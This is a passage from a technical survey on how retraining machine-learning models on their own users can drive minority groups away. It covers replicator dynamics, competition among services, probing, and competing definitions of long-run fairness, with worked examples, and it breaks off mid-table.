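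Hashimoto and colleagues extend the test to any smooth retention rule in which a group's next user count depends on its current count and its risk. Saig and Rosenfeld find a similar instability under imitation, where a mixed population can be a steady state of ideal retraining but an unstable one.

The analysis also assumes a single service. Dean and colleagues conclude that repeated retraining leads to better outcomes when users can choose among several. In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) describe a problem that can arise in the same situation, which they call the overspecialization trap. In their model, each user goes to a habitually preferred service with probability τ and otherwise picks the service with the lowest loss for them. Each service learns only from the users it gets. They prove that if τ is at least one half, there are markets where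 some service ends up with a model that is arbitrarily bad for the population as a whole, even though one model could serve everybody well.

The two results are compatible because Dean and colleagues measure the loss people experience on the services they actually use, while Narang and colleagues measure a service's loss on everyone, including people who never use it. In Narang and colleagues' example, the trapped service makes no errors on the users who prefer it, so its own data would not show a problem.

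## Which groups remain in the long run

Hashimoto and colleagues' test shows whether a small imbalance between groups grows, but not what the final mix of groups will be. Saig and Rosenfeld work out the final mix for services that spread by imitation or word of mouth. They prove that with ideal retraining, the population generally settles only once a single group is left. Several groups can remain if training is imperfect, new users keep arriving regardless of quality, or people can switch to a rival service.

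### Accuracy as fitness

Saig and Rosenfeld's comparison of accuracy with biological fitness has a formal version, the *evolutionary prediction game*, in which each group's fitness is the model's expected accuracy for that group:

$$F_k(s) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim T(s)}\bigl[\mathrm{acc}_k(h)\bigr].$$

Here, s is the list of the groups' shares, T is the training method, and h is the model T produces from data with that mix of users. Group B's share affects group A's fitness only because the company trains one model on everybody's data.

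The theorems cover replicator dynamics and many other continuous rules under which shares move, on the whole, towards the groups with higher accuracy. In one of Saig and Rosenfeld's examples, a user who gets a correct response invites a friend from the same group with probability α, and any user may leave with probability β. If everyone uses the service once per round, a group's user count is multiplied each round by

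$$1 + \alpha\,\mathrm{acc}_k - \beta .$$

Suppose α is 0.2, the model is 90 percent accurate for A and 80 percent for B, and each group starts with 1,000 users. If β is 0.17, A grows by 1 percent per round and B shrinks by 1 percent. After 100 rounds, B has 366 users, or 12 percent of the total. If β is 0.1, A grows by 8 percent per round and B by 6 percent. After 100 rounds, B has about 339,000 users but is still only 13 percent of the total. B's share tends to zero in both cases, so both count as extinction under the theorems.

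### A model trained once

If the company never retrains the model, the group with the highest accuracy eventually makes up nearly all users, as in the earlier replicator example. Saig and Rosenfeld prove that this end state is stable and that average accuracy never falls along the way. If the model is 90 percent accurate for one group and 80 percent for the other, average accuracy rises from 85 percent when the groups are equal in size towards 90 percent, although the model hasn't improved.

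Under replicator dynamics in continuous time, it is easy to calculate how fast the average rises. Writing a_k for group k's accuracy and ā for the average,

$$\frac{d\bar a}{dt} = \sum_k s_k\,(a_k-\bar a)\,a_k = \sum_k s_k\,(a_k-\bar a)^2 ,$$

which is the variance of accuracy across users' groups. The average therefore rises fastest when the model serves users most unequally, and it stops rising when the worse-served group has gone.

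The most accurately served group may not be the one that remains if other groups tolerate more error. Saig and Rosenfeld allow for this by defining a group's fitness as its accuracy minus the minimum its users require. Suppose two groups start out equal in size, with accuracy of 90 percent for A and 80 percent for B, and A's users require 75 percent while B's require only 60. A's fitness is then 0.15 and B's is 0.20, so B eventually makes up the whole population. Average fitness rises, but average accuracy falls from 85 to 80 percent.

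### Retraining with unlimited data

Retraining makes each group's accuracy depend on the mix of users, so it is no longer obvious from the first model which group will remain. Saig and Rosenfeld analyse an idealised case in which the company has unlimited data and always finds the most accurate model of the type it uses.

In one example, a linear classifier trained on 70 percent A users and 30 percent B users is about 97 percent accurate for A and 78 percent accurate for B. If the company kept this classifier while A's share of users, s, changed, its overall accuracy would be 78 + 19s percent, which rises linearly from 91.3 percent at s = 0.7 to 93.2 percent at s = 0.8. A company that retrained at s = 0.8 could still choose the old classifier, so its best achievable accuracy there is at least 93.2 percent.

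The same reasoning applies to every classifier and every mix, so the best achievable accuracy is a curve that never falls below any of these lines and touches one of them at each point. This makes the curve *convex*, or curved upwards like a bowl. Its slope at any mix is the slope of the line it touches there, which is A's accuracy minus B's.

A's share rises where the curve slopes upwards, because A has the higher accuracy there, and falls where the curve slopes downwards, because B does. In either case, the population moves towards a mix with higher overall accuracy. A bowl-shaped curve has no peak in the middle, so this movement can only end with all A or all B. The bottom of the bowl, where both groups get the same accuracy, is also a steady state, but any small change in the mix moves the population away from it. In Saig and Rosenfeld's example, the bottom is at an even split.

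The proof also works for losses other than the error rate. In the earlier example of estimating a mean, where A's data equal +1 and B's equal −1, average-loss training sets θ to 2s − 1. The groups' risks are 4(1 − s)² and 4s², and the average loss is

$$4s(1-s)^2 + 4(1-s)s^2 = 4s(1-s).$$

Because the curve shows average loss, it peaks when the groups are evenly split and falls to zero when only one group is left.

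In the version of that example with arrivals, the even split became stable if users were impatient enough. Without arrivals, impatience has no such effect. Saig and Rosenfeld prove that, with two groups, only single-group states are stable whenever retention rises with accuracy, so newcomers, not departures, stabilized the even split in the earlier version.

Retraining can make the outcome depend on the starting mix of groups. If the tipping point is at 30 percent group A, then A takes over from a starting share of 35 percent. If there is no tipping point, the same group takes over from every mixed starting point. Saig and Rosenfeld simulated a case with three groups and seven steady states, of which only the three with a single remaining group were stable.

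Groups can coexist under ideal retraining if they share the same best model and get the same accuracy from it. Any mix of such groups is a steady state. A very flexible speech recognizer might come close to being the best model for every group by adapting to each accent, but its accuracy could still differ between groups if one group's speech is harder to recognize. If the accuracies are 95 and 93 percent, the ratio of the first group's share to the second's grows by about 2.2 percent per round under replicator dynamics. The second group's share then takes about 216 rounds to fall from 50 to 1 percent, or about four years if the company retrains every week.

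A whole range of group shares can also be in equilibrium. Suppose one compromise model is equally accurate for both groups and remains the best choice whenever group A makes up between 40 and 60 percent of users. Shares then stay constant anywhere in that range. A disturbance that keeps the mix within the range neither grows nor dies out, but one that pushes the mix outside it starts a shift towards a single group.

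### How imperfect training lets groups coexist

The bowl shape depends on the company always finding the most accurate model. Real training methods fall short of this, and Saig and Rosenfeld show that the resulting errors can make a mixed population stable.

The number of errors is hard to minimize directly, so training usually minimizes a substitute, called a proxy loss. A support vector machine, for example, uses the hinge loss, which also depends on how far a point lies from the model's cutoff. In Saig and Rosenfeld's construction, each user has a number between −1 and 1, and the correct label is its sign. Most of group A's numbers are negative and tend to be far from zero, while the rest are clustered just above zero. Group B is the mirror image.

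If A is the larger group, most labels are negative. With strong regularization, which here keeps the classifier's slope small, the support vector machine moves its cutoff above zero and mislabels the small positive numbers. Most of these belong to A, so being larger hurts A. For instance, if three quarters of A's numbers are negative and the cutoff is at 0.1, A's error rate is 4.75 percent and B's is 0.75 percent. A loses share until the groups are equal, when the cutoff is back at zero and the classifier makes no errors. Changing the amount of regularization can give this example one, three or five steady states.

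**Memorization.** Saig and Rosenfeld also trained a neural network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Four fifths of group A's images were even digits, and four fifths of group B's were odd. They relabeled 20 percent of group A's even digits as the next even digit and 20 percent of group B's odd digits as the next odd digit. The test labels contained the same noise, so a network that recognized every digit correctly would score only 84 percent (100 minus 20 percent of 80).

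The two groups were in a stable balance, with a test accuracy of 80.4 percent. Accuracy on the training data was 98.7 percent, so the network had memorized most of the wrong labels. This helps the smaller group. For example, a model that learned only from A, by copying the label of a matching training image, would repeat the errors in A's even digits but get odd digits right. It would score 74 percent on A, whose images are mostly even, but 80 percent on B. A few B users would therefore do better than the majority and gain share. Noisy labels alone would not have this effect, which arises because each group's noise affects the digits that the other group has fewer of.

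When training data is limited, data from one group can improve accuracy for another, even if their users differ. In an experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, Saig and Rosenfeld gave group A the original pictures and group B the same pictures flipped left to right. A network trained on one group alone was 92.6 percent accurate for that group. Training on an even mix raised accuracy to 93.5 percent for both groups, because flipped pictures add variety to the training data.

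But the mixture was unstable. The larger group still had slightly higher accuracy, so it kept growing, and its error rate rose from 6.5 to 7.4 percent as the other group disappeared. Under ideal retraining, overall accuracy can never fall like this. Saig and Rosenfeld could keep the mixture stable by reweighting the training data, but this requires knowing which mixture to aim for.

Limited data also makes the CIFAR-10 mixture unstable. With unlimited data, a flexible enough network could classify images in both orientations equally well, and every mix would be a steady state.

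The accuracies in both experiments come from real networks, but the users' reactions are simulated, and Saig and Rosenfeld designed the groups to complement each other. The experiments show that ordinary training can produce coexistence, as well as mixtures that benefit everyone and still collapse. They don't show how often either happens among real groups, such as speakers of different dialects.

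### Extinction and constant arrivals

Extinction is possible in Saig and Rosenfeld's model because it leaves out the constant arrivals of the retention equation, which they describe as a strong and balanced influx. A small change to the fixed-model example connects the two approaches. Suppose the shares first change by replicator dynamics, with accuracies of 90 and 80 percent. Then newcomers, half from each group, replace a fraction m of the existing users. In a steady state, B's share x satisfies

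$$x = (1-m)\,\frac{0.8\,x}{0.9-0.1x} + \frac m2 .$$

| Newcomers per round, as a fraction of all users | B's long-run share |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 1% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 29% |

Even a small inflow of new users keeps a group from disappearing, but the group keeps a substantial share only if newcomers make up a substantial part of the population. In the example of estimating a mean, group B's share fell towards zero because group A's loyal users came to far outnumber the newcomers.

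Constant arrivals matter most if the company later improves its model, because new B users will arrive in the next round and benefit. If growth depends entirely on invitations, group B has to regrow from its remaining users, however few there are.

### When users can move to another service

In Dean and colleagues' model of choice between services, each service also adjusts its model to lower the average loss of its current users. Dean and colleagues prove that the *total risk*, the average loss across all people on the services they use, never rises, although individual groups or services may be worse off for a while. Users lower the total risk when they move between services while the models stay fixed, and services lower it when they retrain while their users stay fixed.

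The stable outcomes are almost always *segmented*, meaning that each group uses only one service. The proof is close to Saig and Rosenfeld's. If every service trains optimally, the lowest achievable total risk is a concave function of how the groups divide their activity, so its low points are at the extremes. These extremes are markets in which every group uses one service and strictly prefers it, whereas with a single service they were populations with only one group. The exception is a group divided between services that are all ideal for it, but a tiny change in the groups' risks is enough to upset that balance.

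Specialization can help a neglected group, but there may be several stable ways to divide the market. In an example adapted from Dean and colleagues, groups A and B each make up 45 percent of the population and group C makes up 10 percent. Each model is a single number, and a group's risk is the squared distance between that number and the group's ideal, which is 0 for A, 1 for B and 6 for C.

| | Risk of A | Risk of B | Risk of C | Total risk |
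|---|---|---|---|---|
| One service for everyone | 1.10 | 0.003 | 24.5 | 2.95 |
| Two services: A on one, B and C on the other | 0 | 0.83 | 16.7 | 2.05 |
| Two services: A and B on one, C on the other | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.23 |

Both divisions of the market are stable, and the newcomer's first model determines which one occurs. With one service, the model is 1.05. If a second service enters with a model of 1.5 and people switch immediately, only C prefers it, and the newcomer retrains on C and serves it perfectly. If it enters at 0.5 instead, it attracts A, while B and C stay with the old service. C gets a better model because the old service no longer has to suit A, but B's risk rises from almost nothing to 0.83 because B now shares the service only with C.

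Dean and colleagues found similar effects in a simulation with 50 groups, in which they repeatedly split one service into two and let the market settle. Total risk fell as the number of services grew, but some groups ended up with a higher risk than before.

One simulation used real commuting data from California's 2018 census data to model people switching between three services that predicted their commuting times. The six racial groups in the simulation made up between 1.2 and 61 percent of the population. Each group started out divided almost evenly between the services and ended up on just one.

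A low total risk doesn't guarantee good service for a small group. If C made up only 1 percent of the population in the example above, grouping it with B would give a total risk of 0.245, slightly below the 0.248 from giving C its own service, but C's risk would be about 24 when grouped with B. Dean and colleagues point out that the worst-served group's risk can be arbitrarily high even when the total is as low as possible.

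### When a competitor protects a badly served group

A group benefits most from competition when it makes up a large share of some service's users. This depends on how freely people switch, which Narang and colleagues represent by τ, the probability that a person stays with their usual service.

To see how much habit matters, suppose 90 percent of people belong to group A, with data equal to +1, and 10 percent to group B, with data equal to −1. The habitual users in each group are split evenly between two services. Of the users who shop around, those in group A all end up at one service and those in group B at the other. Each service then sets its model to the mean of its users' data.

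| Probability of using the habitual service, τ | B's share of the service it prefers | B's average risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 2.62 |
| 0.9 | 12% | 3.22 |
| Only one service exists | 10% | 3.24 |

When people nearly always follow habit, a competitor barely helps B, because A users form the majority on both services. The result would be different if B's speakers had always used the same small service. That service would already be training mostly on their speech, and strong habits would keep it that way.

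People also need to know which service is better for them. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) tests this in simulated markets where platforms report how well their items match a user's query. Users and platforms have different centres of interest, and each platform offers 24 items close to its own. When nothing assessed the reports, the average user did worse than on the original platform alone, no matter how many platforms there were. In a market that benefited users on average, about a third still did worse than on the original platform. In a separate test, adding weaker platforms did not improve the best option available.

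*Learning from Streaming Data when Users Choose* (2024) describes a tension between specializing models, which can make them more accurate for a service's own users, and performing well across the whole population. A specialized service protects its users only while they can use it. If the only service that recognizes an accent well closes or becomes too expensive, its users have to fall back on models trained without their data.

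Narang and colleagues measured this gap in simulations with real datasets. One simulation used records of 38,221 people from the 2018 Alabama census and five services that predicted whether a person had a job. After training only on its own users, one service was about 60 percent accurate for the whole population, about 18 percentage points below a model trained on everybody. The researchers assigned habitual services by clustering people with similar characteristics, so they built some of the specialization into the setup.

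The proposed remedy is *probing*, in which a service trains on labels from its competitors' models as well as on its own users' data. The service collects inputs that represent the whole population and asks one or more competitors to label them. In the most targeted version, it sends each person's input to the service that person would normally use. Probing raised the weak service's accuracy on the census task from about 60 to 78 percent, and in a further test, as few as 50 queries were enough to reach about 78 percent. On a set of film ratings, probing reduced the weak service's squared error from about 6.2 to 3.5.

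Probing requires inputs that resemble those of the missing users, even if the users themselves never come back. A speech company, for example, would need recordings of the accent whose speakers have left, and a competitor that transcribes that accent well enough to learn from. Narang and colleagues' guarantee includes a term for errors in the labels taken from competitors, so it offers little protection to a group for which every service's model performs poorly.

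## Definitions of long-run fairness

A speech recognizer that has lost every speaker of one accent can still be equally accurate for everyone who uses it. Whether that is fair depends on the definition, and research on users who leave offers at least five. Some compare how many people from each group use the model, and others compare how well it works for them.

### Definitions based on participation

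The most demanding is Chen and colleagues' *asymptotically fair participation*, under which the participation density of every group has to tend to 1:

$$d_k(t) \to 1 \ \text{ almost surely as } t \to \infty, \ \text{ for every group } k .$$

"Almost surely" means with probability 1. The definition includes this phrase because chance affects who stays and who returns in Chen and colleagues' model. An earlier workshop paper, *Fairness In a Non-Stationary Environment From an Optimal Control Perspective*, used the name "asymptotic fairness". The definition applies to a whole sequence of models, so a company may favour one group for a while if this eventually brings everybody in. Chen and colleagues add that the condition is much harder to meet when the groups' densities are very unequal at first.

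*Preserved representation*, which Zhang and colleagues study, is a weaker condition. The ratio of the groups' user counts has to tend to the ratio of their arrivals:

$$\frac{N_A}{N_B} \to \frac{b_A}{b_B} .$$

Under the retention equation, this happens when both groups end up with the same retention rate, however low it is. If 1,000 people from each group arrive per round, a retention rate of 90 percent gives 10,000 users in each group, and a rate of 10 percent gives about 1,111. Both outcomes are equally fair by this definition. The definition also uses arrivals as the standard of comparison, which is a problem if years of bad service have discouraged people in group B from trying the product. Few people from group B then arrive, so the definition can be met even though group B has few users.

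Raab and colleagues compare the groups' densities with each other. They limit the variance of density across the K groups to a tolerance ε:

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(d_k-\bar d\,\bigr)^2 \le \varepsilon ,$$

where d̄ is the average density. With two groups, the variance is a quarter of the squared gap, so a tolerance of 0.01 lets their densities differ by up to 20 percentage points. With many groups, the same tolerance can hide a disaster. If 99 groups have a density of 80 percent and one has a density of zero, the variance is only about 0.006.

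The variance is also zero if nobody from any group takes part. Raab and colleagues address this by having the company minimize the sum of d_k R_k over the groups. Their losses run from −1 to 0, so each extra user lowers the total. In their quarter-circle illustration, the total loss is about −1.20 for the model that treats both groups equally and about −0.91 for the model that drives away nearly all of group 2, so the company has its own reason to choose the fair model. If the losses were error rates, which are never negative, the company could minimize the total by driving everyone away, which would bring it to zero.

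### Definitions based on the quality of service

Hashimoto and colleagues try to keep down the highest risk that any group has in any round:

$$R_{\max}^{T} = \max_{k,\,t}\, R_k(t) ,$$

where t runs over all T rounds. To turn this into a test that a system can pass or fail, someone has to choose a limit. No single limit suits every problem. In the example of estimating a mean, where the groups' data are +1 and −1, the worst-off group's risk can never be below 1, so a lower limit would make fairness impossible.

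This definition does not require equality. Under it, error rates of 1 percent for one group and 10 percent for the other are better than 11 percent for both. But limiting a group's risk also limits how far the group can shrink. If 1,000 people join a group each round and the fraction who leave equals its error rate, the group will have at least 5,000 users in the long run as long as that rate never exceeds 20 percent.

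Raab and colleagues object that a company may struggle to justify such an approach to its stakeholders, because the approach changes what the company optimizes without setting an explicit fairness target. A limit on the gap between two participation rates is easier to explain, and outsiders who know the number of prospective users can check it more easily.

Saig and Rosenfeld arrive at *equal accuracy among the groups still present* without anyone imposing it. It holds at every Nash equilibrium of their evolutionary prediction game, which here means a mix of users in which every group with a positive share gets the highest accuracy of any group:

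$$s_k > 0 \ \Longrightarrow\ F_k(s) = \max_j F_j(s) .$$

Under imitation, the mix of groups can stay the same only if the remaining groups get equal accuracy. The retention equation has no such requirement, since constant arrivals can hold two groups at 10,000 and 5,000 users with error rates of 10 and 20 percent, respectively.

An absent group can't get higher accuracy than the groups present, and its accuracy may be far lower. In the mean example, once only group A remains, A's risk is 0 and any B user who tried the service would have a risk of 4. Saig and Rosenfeld raise the possibility that a system looks fair today because it drove some groups out in the past.

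Two other ideas have similar names. *Unintended Selection* (Raab and Liu, 2021) defines long-term fairness as groups of fixed size ending up with equal proportions of qualified people, such as people who would repay a loan. *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2023) concerns equality among the organizations that contribute training data, where those with fewer resources should eventually get a model as good as everyone else's.

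### Four test cases

The table applies the five definitions to four outcomes, assuming that people leave because of errors and that all groups get equally bad service in the first outcome.

| Definition | All groups shrink to nothing together | One group is gone and the rest get equal service | All groups settle at 30% participation | A good steady state follows a long bad period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
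| Asymptotically fair participation | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Preserved representation | Passes | Fails | Passes if arrivals are in proportion to group size | Passes |
| Low variance of participation | Passes | Fails, unless there are many groups | Passes | Passes |
| Bounded worst-group risk | Fails | Fails | Depends on the error rates | Fails |
| Equal accuracy among groups present | Passes | Passes | Depends on the error rates | Passes |

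When arrivals are constant, preserved representation holds perfectly even in the worst possible collapse, where everyone leaves after a single round. Each group then consists only of that round's newcomers, so the group sizes are in the same ratio as the arrivals.

Chen and colleagues support their own definition with the case in which every group loses its users. They point out that this outcome would satisfy a condition based on disparity amplification, the growth of gaps between groups that Hashimoto and colleagues describe. That is correct if the condition only forbids the gaps from growing. But Hashimoto and colleagues aim to limit the worst group's risk, and errors frequent enough to drive out every group's users would exceed any sensible limit.

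Bounded worst-group risk rules out the case where a group has gone missing, because the group must have had a high risk in the rounds when it left. An auditor who arrived later could not see that risk in the current usage data. The company has the same difficulty. Hashimoto and colleagues note that no training method can control the risk of a group that has almost no chance of appearing in the data.

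A participation density of 30 percent may be a poor result or a good one. Under the stay-or-return rule with the earlier values (q = 0.1 and r = 0.05), it corresponds to random errors on about 13 percent of requests. But density also depends on whom the company counts as a prospective user. If it counts everyone who owns a phone, 30 percent might be everybody who wants a voice assistant. And if one group is more patient than another, both can settle at 30 percent with very different error rates.

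A limit depends only on what happens eventually, so a definition based on limits gives the same result whether a bad period lasts ten rounds or ten thousand. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness. Bounded worst-group risk is the only one of the five definitions that covers every round. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) also applies its constraint at every step, but to the difference between two groups' expected utility. This rules out a long period in which one group does much worse than the other, but not one in which both do badly.

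### Why full participation is out of reach

Asymptotically fair participation gives the most sensible result in the first two cases, but it is almost impossible to achieve under Chen and colleagues' stay-or-return rule, in which an active user who gets an error stays only with probability q.

In a group of 1,000 people, the density changes in steps of 0.001, so it can tend to 1 only if all 1,000 people are active in every round from some point on. If one of them keeps getting errors indefinitely, with the same chance of leaving, 1 − q, after each error, that person is certain to leave again and again, each time lowering the density to 0.999 or below.

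Under this rule, the definition therefore allows each user only a finite number of errors, after which the models must be right about everyone forever. This is also enough to satisfy the definition, because absent users then gradually return and nobody leaves again, so the density tends to 1.

Getting close to full participation is also demanding. With q = 0.1 and r = 0.05, and errors that fall on people at random, a density of 99 percent requires an error rate below about 0.056 percent, or one request in 1,800. If the errors always affect the same people, the model can misclassify about 1.1 percent of the group. (The same calculation gave a density of 0.81 when the model permanently misclassified 20 percent.)

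Chen and colleagues argue that the feedback loop can make every group's risk tend to zero, because a better model attracts more users, who supply more data, which improves the next model. More data removes errors caused by having too few examples, but not those that arise because one model has to suit two groups with conflicting needs, or because two people say the same words and mean different things.

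They also prove that full participation is stable, under a certain condition, in a simplified model that tracks only the groups' densities. This doesn't solve the problem, because full participation is a steady state of that model only if nobody leaves. When everyone in a group is active, the model sets the group's density in the next round equal to the fraction who stay.

The simulation results don't meet the definition either. On the Adult data with the one-error rule, Chen and colleagues' method did better than all six alternatives they tested, but the minority group's density still fell from 0.4 to 0.32, while the majority group's reached 1.

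### Weaker versions

A company could instead aim for a minimum long-run density, such as 90 percent for every group. With the same q and r, the model could then permanently misclassify up to 10.6 percent of a group. If the errors are random, however, the error rate still has to stay below about 0.6 percent, which few products could achieve for every group.

Another option, which Chen and colleagues use for their calculations, is to replace the infinite future with a final round T and look for the models that give the best densities in that round. The best densities depend on how they combine the groups. One measure they suggest is the sum of the densities, and another is based on the logarithm of each density. Suppose one plan ends with densities of 1 and 0.32 and another with 0.65 for both groups. The first plan has the higher sum, 1.32 to 1.30, but the second does better on the average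 of −log d_k, where lower is better, by 0.43 to 0.57, because the logarithm penalizes very low densities much more heavily.

Zhang and colleagues relax preserved representation by comparing each steady state with the best one available. They first find the decisions that bring N_A/N_B as close as possible to b_A/b_B, and then also accept any decision that leaves the ratio at most Δ farther from b_A/b_B. At least one decision qualifies whenever some decision leads to a stable steady state. But if arrivals are equal and the closest achievable ratio is three to one, that ratio counts as perfectly fair.

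The tolerance also treats the groups differently because it applies to a ratio. If arrivals are equal, an even split is achievable, and Δ is 0.5, then the ratio N_A/N_B may lie between 0.5 and 1.5, so group A may shrink to half the size of group B, but B may shrink only to two thirds the size of A.

A company can also treat fairness as one objective to weigh against others. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* recommends this approach for recommenders. The system optimizes engagement and fairness together over a period, without having to satisfy a strict constraint at each step. It can therefore accept a temporary imbalance that leads to better results later, but the company has to decide how much engagement would justify a given amount of unfairness.

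Requiring parity only on average over time is weaker still. Suppose a service favours group A for 50 rounds and then group B for 50 rounds, so that each group's density alternates between 90 and 10 percent. Both groups average 50 percent, so the service passes, even though one group is at 10 percent in every round. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) describes a model in which similar swings arise without anyone planning them. When neither group has an advantage, the groups reach parity on average over the long term, but chance repeatedly opens a gap between them that later closes. If one group has even a very small advantage from network effects, the gap can become permanent. Parity at one moment is weak evidence of fairness in such a system, because the gap is likely to return.

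### The worst-off group or the average

Hashimoto and colleagues take their goal from the political philosopher John Rawls. They treat accuracy as a resource that a company distributes among its users, and apply his *difference principle*, which favours the arrangement that is best for the worst-off group. Rawls also argued that such an arrangement is stable, because even the people who get least from it will consent to it and try to maintain it. Users of a machine learning system give the equivalent of consent by staying.

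Utilitarians would instead choose whatever is best in total, or equivalently on average. The difference can be large. The table uses the mean example again, with 90 percent of users in group A (data equal to +1) and 10 percent in group B (data equal to −1).

| Aim | Model, θ | Risk of A | Risk of B | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average risk | 0.80 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| Lowest average of the squared risks | 0.35 | 0.42 | 1.82 | 0.56 |
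| Lowest worst-group risk | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Moving from the top row to the bottom row lowers each B user's risk by 2.24 and raises each A user's by 0.96. There are nine A users for every B user, so the total harm is nearly four times the total benefit. The worst-group aim would still lead to θ = 0 if B made up only one user in a million.

Hashimoto and colleagues accept that their approach inherits the standard criticisms of Rawls. In one of the three they cite, Dennis Mueller and colleagues objected in 1974 that Rawls's principle assumes extreme aversion to risk. In the example, people with a 90% chance of being in group A would choose θ = 0 only if they cared about nothing except the worst case.

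The economist John Harsanyi proposed utilitarianism with diminishing returns as an alternative in 1975. Under this view, an improvement counts for more if it goes to someone who is badly off, but the number of people affected still matters. The middle row of the table shows one version of this idea. It lowers B's risk nearly two thirds of the way from 3.24 to 1, and harms A about 40 percent as much as lowering it all the way would.

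J. E. J. Altham objected in 1973 that the principle concerns an abstract worst-off group, not actual demographic groups or individuals. For a machine learning system, the result therefore depends on how someone divides the users. Suppose the model makes no errors for half of group B and gets 40 percent of requests wrong for the other half. B's average error rate of 20 percent would satisfy a limit of 25 percent, but if the two halves counted as separate groups, the second would exceed the limit.

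An audit that compares only groups' averages could also easily miss the people in every group whom a lender excludes. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) modeled a lender that had to meet equality of opportunity, which generally means that qualified applicants from every group have the same chance of approval. Between 15 and 26 percent of each group never received a loan. When the lender had to equalize the groups' outcomes instead, nearly everyone got one.

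Hashimoto and colleagues do not try to settle the philosophical debate between Rawls and the utilitarians. A company that retrains its model does not quite face that choice, because average-loss training is not really utilitarian. It averages only over active users, leaving out people whom the model has driven away. In the example with 200,000 prospective users in group A and 20,000 in group B, the average error among active users was 0.5 percent by round 196, but it would have been 4.5 percent if all prospective users had taken part.

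A utilitarian who counted everybody would give B the same weight in every round, equal to its share of prospective users. This would break the loop between the user mix and the model, because departures would no longer change the weights. B might still get poor service if it started out small, and this is the real point of disagreement between the utilitarian and Rawls.

### Staying and being well served

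Definitions based on participation make sense only if people leave when a service is bad for them, but some people can't leave. Suppose everyone in both groups has to use a speech recognizer at work, and it makes no errors for group A but gets half of group B's requests wrong. Both densities are 100 percent, so the system has full participation and no variance between groups. Only the two definitions based on the quality of service would reveal a problem.

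This can't happen under Chen and colleagues' own rule, where errors always make people likely to leave. How well their definition measures service therefore depends on how well that rule describes real users.

A less extreme version of the same problem arises whenever one group is more patient than another. Suppose each percentage point of error drives away 1 percent of group A's prospective users but 4 percent of group B's. Both groups have a density of 80 percent if the error rate is 20 percent for A and 5 percent for B. A company that equalizes participation this way gives the more patient group an error rate four times as high. If group A is patient because it lacks alternatives, the definition penalizes the people least able to leave.

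Heavy use may be a sign of harm. Raab and colleagues imagine a video platform that maximizes engagement and ends up favouring the users it can engage most strongly, such as unsupervised small children or people vulnerable to disinformation. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* notes that people sometimes engage with content because it offends or enrages them. On such a platform, density could rise while welfare falls.

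Users can also benefit from leaving. In the segmented markets that Dean and colleagues describe, each group may use only the service that suits it best. Each service then has a density of zero for every group that went elsewhere, so it would fail a test of full participation even if every user in the market were served perfectly. Counting people as active if they use any service would fix this, but a single company rarely has the data to do so.

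Definitions based on risk avoid these problems, but checking them requires new data from people who have already left. The choice of loss also matters, because some errors are more harmful than others. Getting a song title wrong and getting the name of a medicine wrong add equally to a speech recognizer's error rate, but the second mistake can do far more damage.

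## Why making each model fair on its own can fail

To treat groups of users fairly, a company can add a *per-round fairness constraint*, a rule that equalizes some statistic between the groups each time the company trains a model. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a rule can make the user population more lopsided over time. This can happen when people leave for reasons other than the statistic that the company equalizes.

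### Four constraints

Zhang and colleagues study decisions based on a single score. For example, a voice assistant might score each sound from 0 to 100 for how closely it resembles the wake word, and switch on if the score reaches a cutoff. The company can set a separate cutoff for each group. In every round, it chooses the cutoffs that minimize the average error over active users, subject to one of four constraints.

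| Constraint | What has to be equal | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| One common threshold | The cutoff | A score of 50 has the same effect for everyone |
| Equal opportunity | The false positive rate | The assistant responds to the same proportion of sounds that are not the wake word |
| Statistical parity | The rate of positive decisions | The assistant switches on for the same proportion of all sounds |
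| Equal loss | The error rate | False alarms and missed requests add up to the same rate |

Equal opportunity can also mean equal true positive rates, the version described earlier for lenders. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis is essentially the same for either version.

### How a constraint can feed the loop

Without a constraint, this company would give each group its own best cutoff in every round. The groups' shares wouldn't matter, because changing A's cutoff has no effect on B. Under the first three constraints, raising one group's cutoff means raising the other's. If the two best cutoffs don't satisfy the constraint, the company has to compromise, giving more weight to the larger group.

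Suppose the best cutoff is 60 for group A and 40 for group B. Even at these cutoffs, the assistant makes errors on 10 percent of A's sounds and 20 percent of B's. With a common cutoff θ, the error rates in percent are

$$R_A = 10 + \frac{(60-\theta)^2}{20}, \qquad R_B = 20 + \frac{(\theta-40)^2}{20} .$$

The average error is lowest when θ is the average of 60 and 40, weighted by the groups' shares. Both groups start with 1,000 users and gain 1,000 per round, and the fraction who leave equals the error rate.

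| Round | Common cutoff | Errors for A | Errors for B | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 50% |
| 5 | 51.3 | 13.7% | 26.4% | 43% |
| 10 | 52.4 | 12.9% | 27.7% | 38% |
| Steady state | 54.5 | 11.5% | 30.6% | 27% |

The values in each column either only rise or only fall. Zhang and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a gain in one group's share leads to a model that keeps more of that group's users and fewer of the other's. They call this requirement the monotonicity condition.

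The condition holds in a wide range of cases. To see why, suppose A's share has just risen and the company switches to a new model. Both the old and new models satisfy the constraint, so the company could have chosen either one in both rounds. If one were better for both groups, the company would have chosen it both times, so the switch must help one group and harm the other. The company switched only when A had more weight, so the switch must help A. If retention falls as errors rise, A then keeps more of its users, B keeps fewer, and A's share rises again.

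Newcomers pull the shares back towards the arrivals ratio, but they never reverse the drift if the groups start in proportion to their arrivals and both grow at first, as they would at a newly launched service. The theorem therefore covers the whole path from launch, whereas the eigenvalue test covers only small disturbances near a steady state.

The limiting ratio given earlier still applies, using the retention rates under the final model. Giving each group its own best cutoff leads to a ratio of two to one, as in the earlier example with the same error rates. The common cutoff worsens the ratio to 2.7 to one.

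| Rule | Errors for A | Errors for B | Users in A | Users in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate best cutoffs, no constraint | 10% | 20% | 10,000 | 5,000 |
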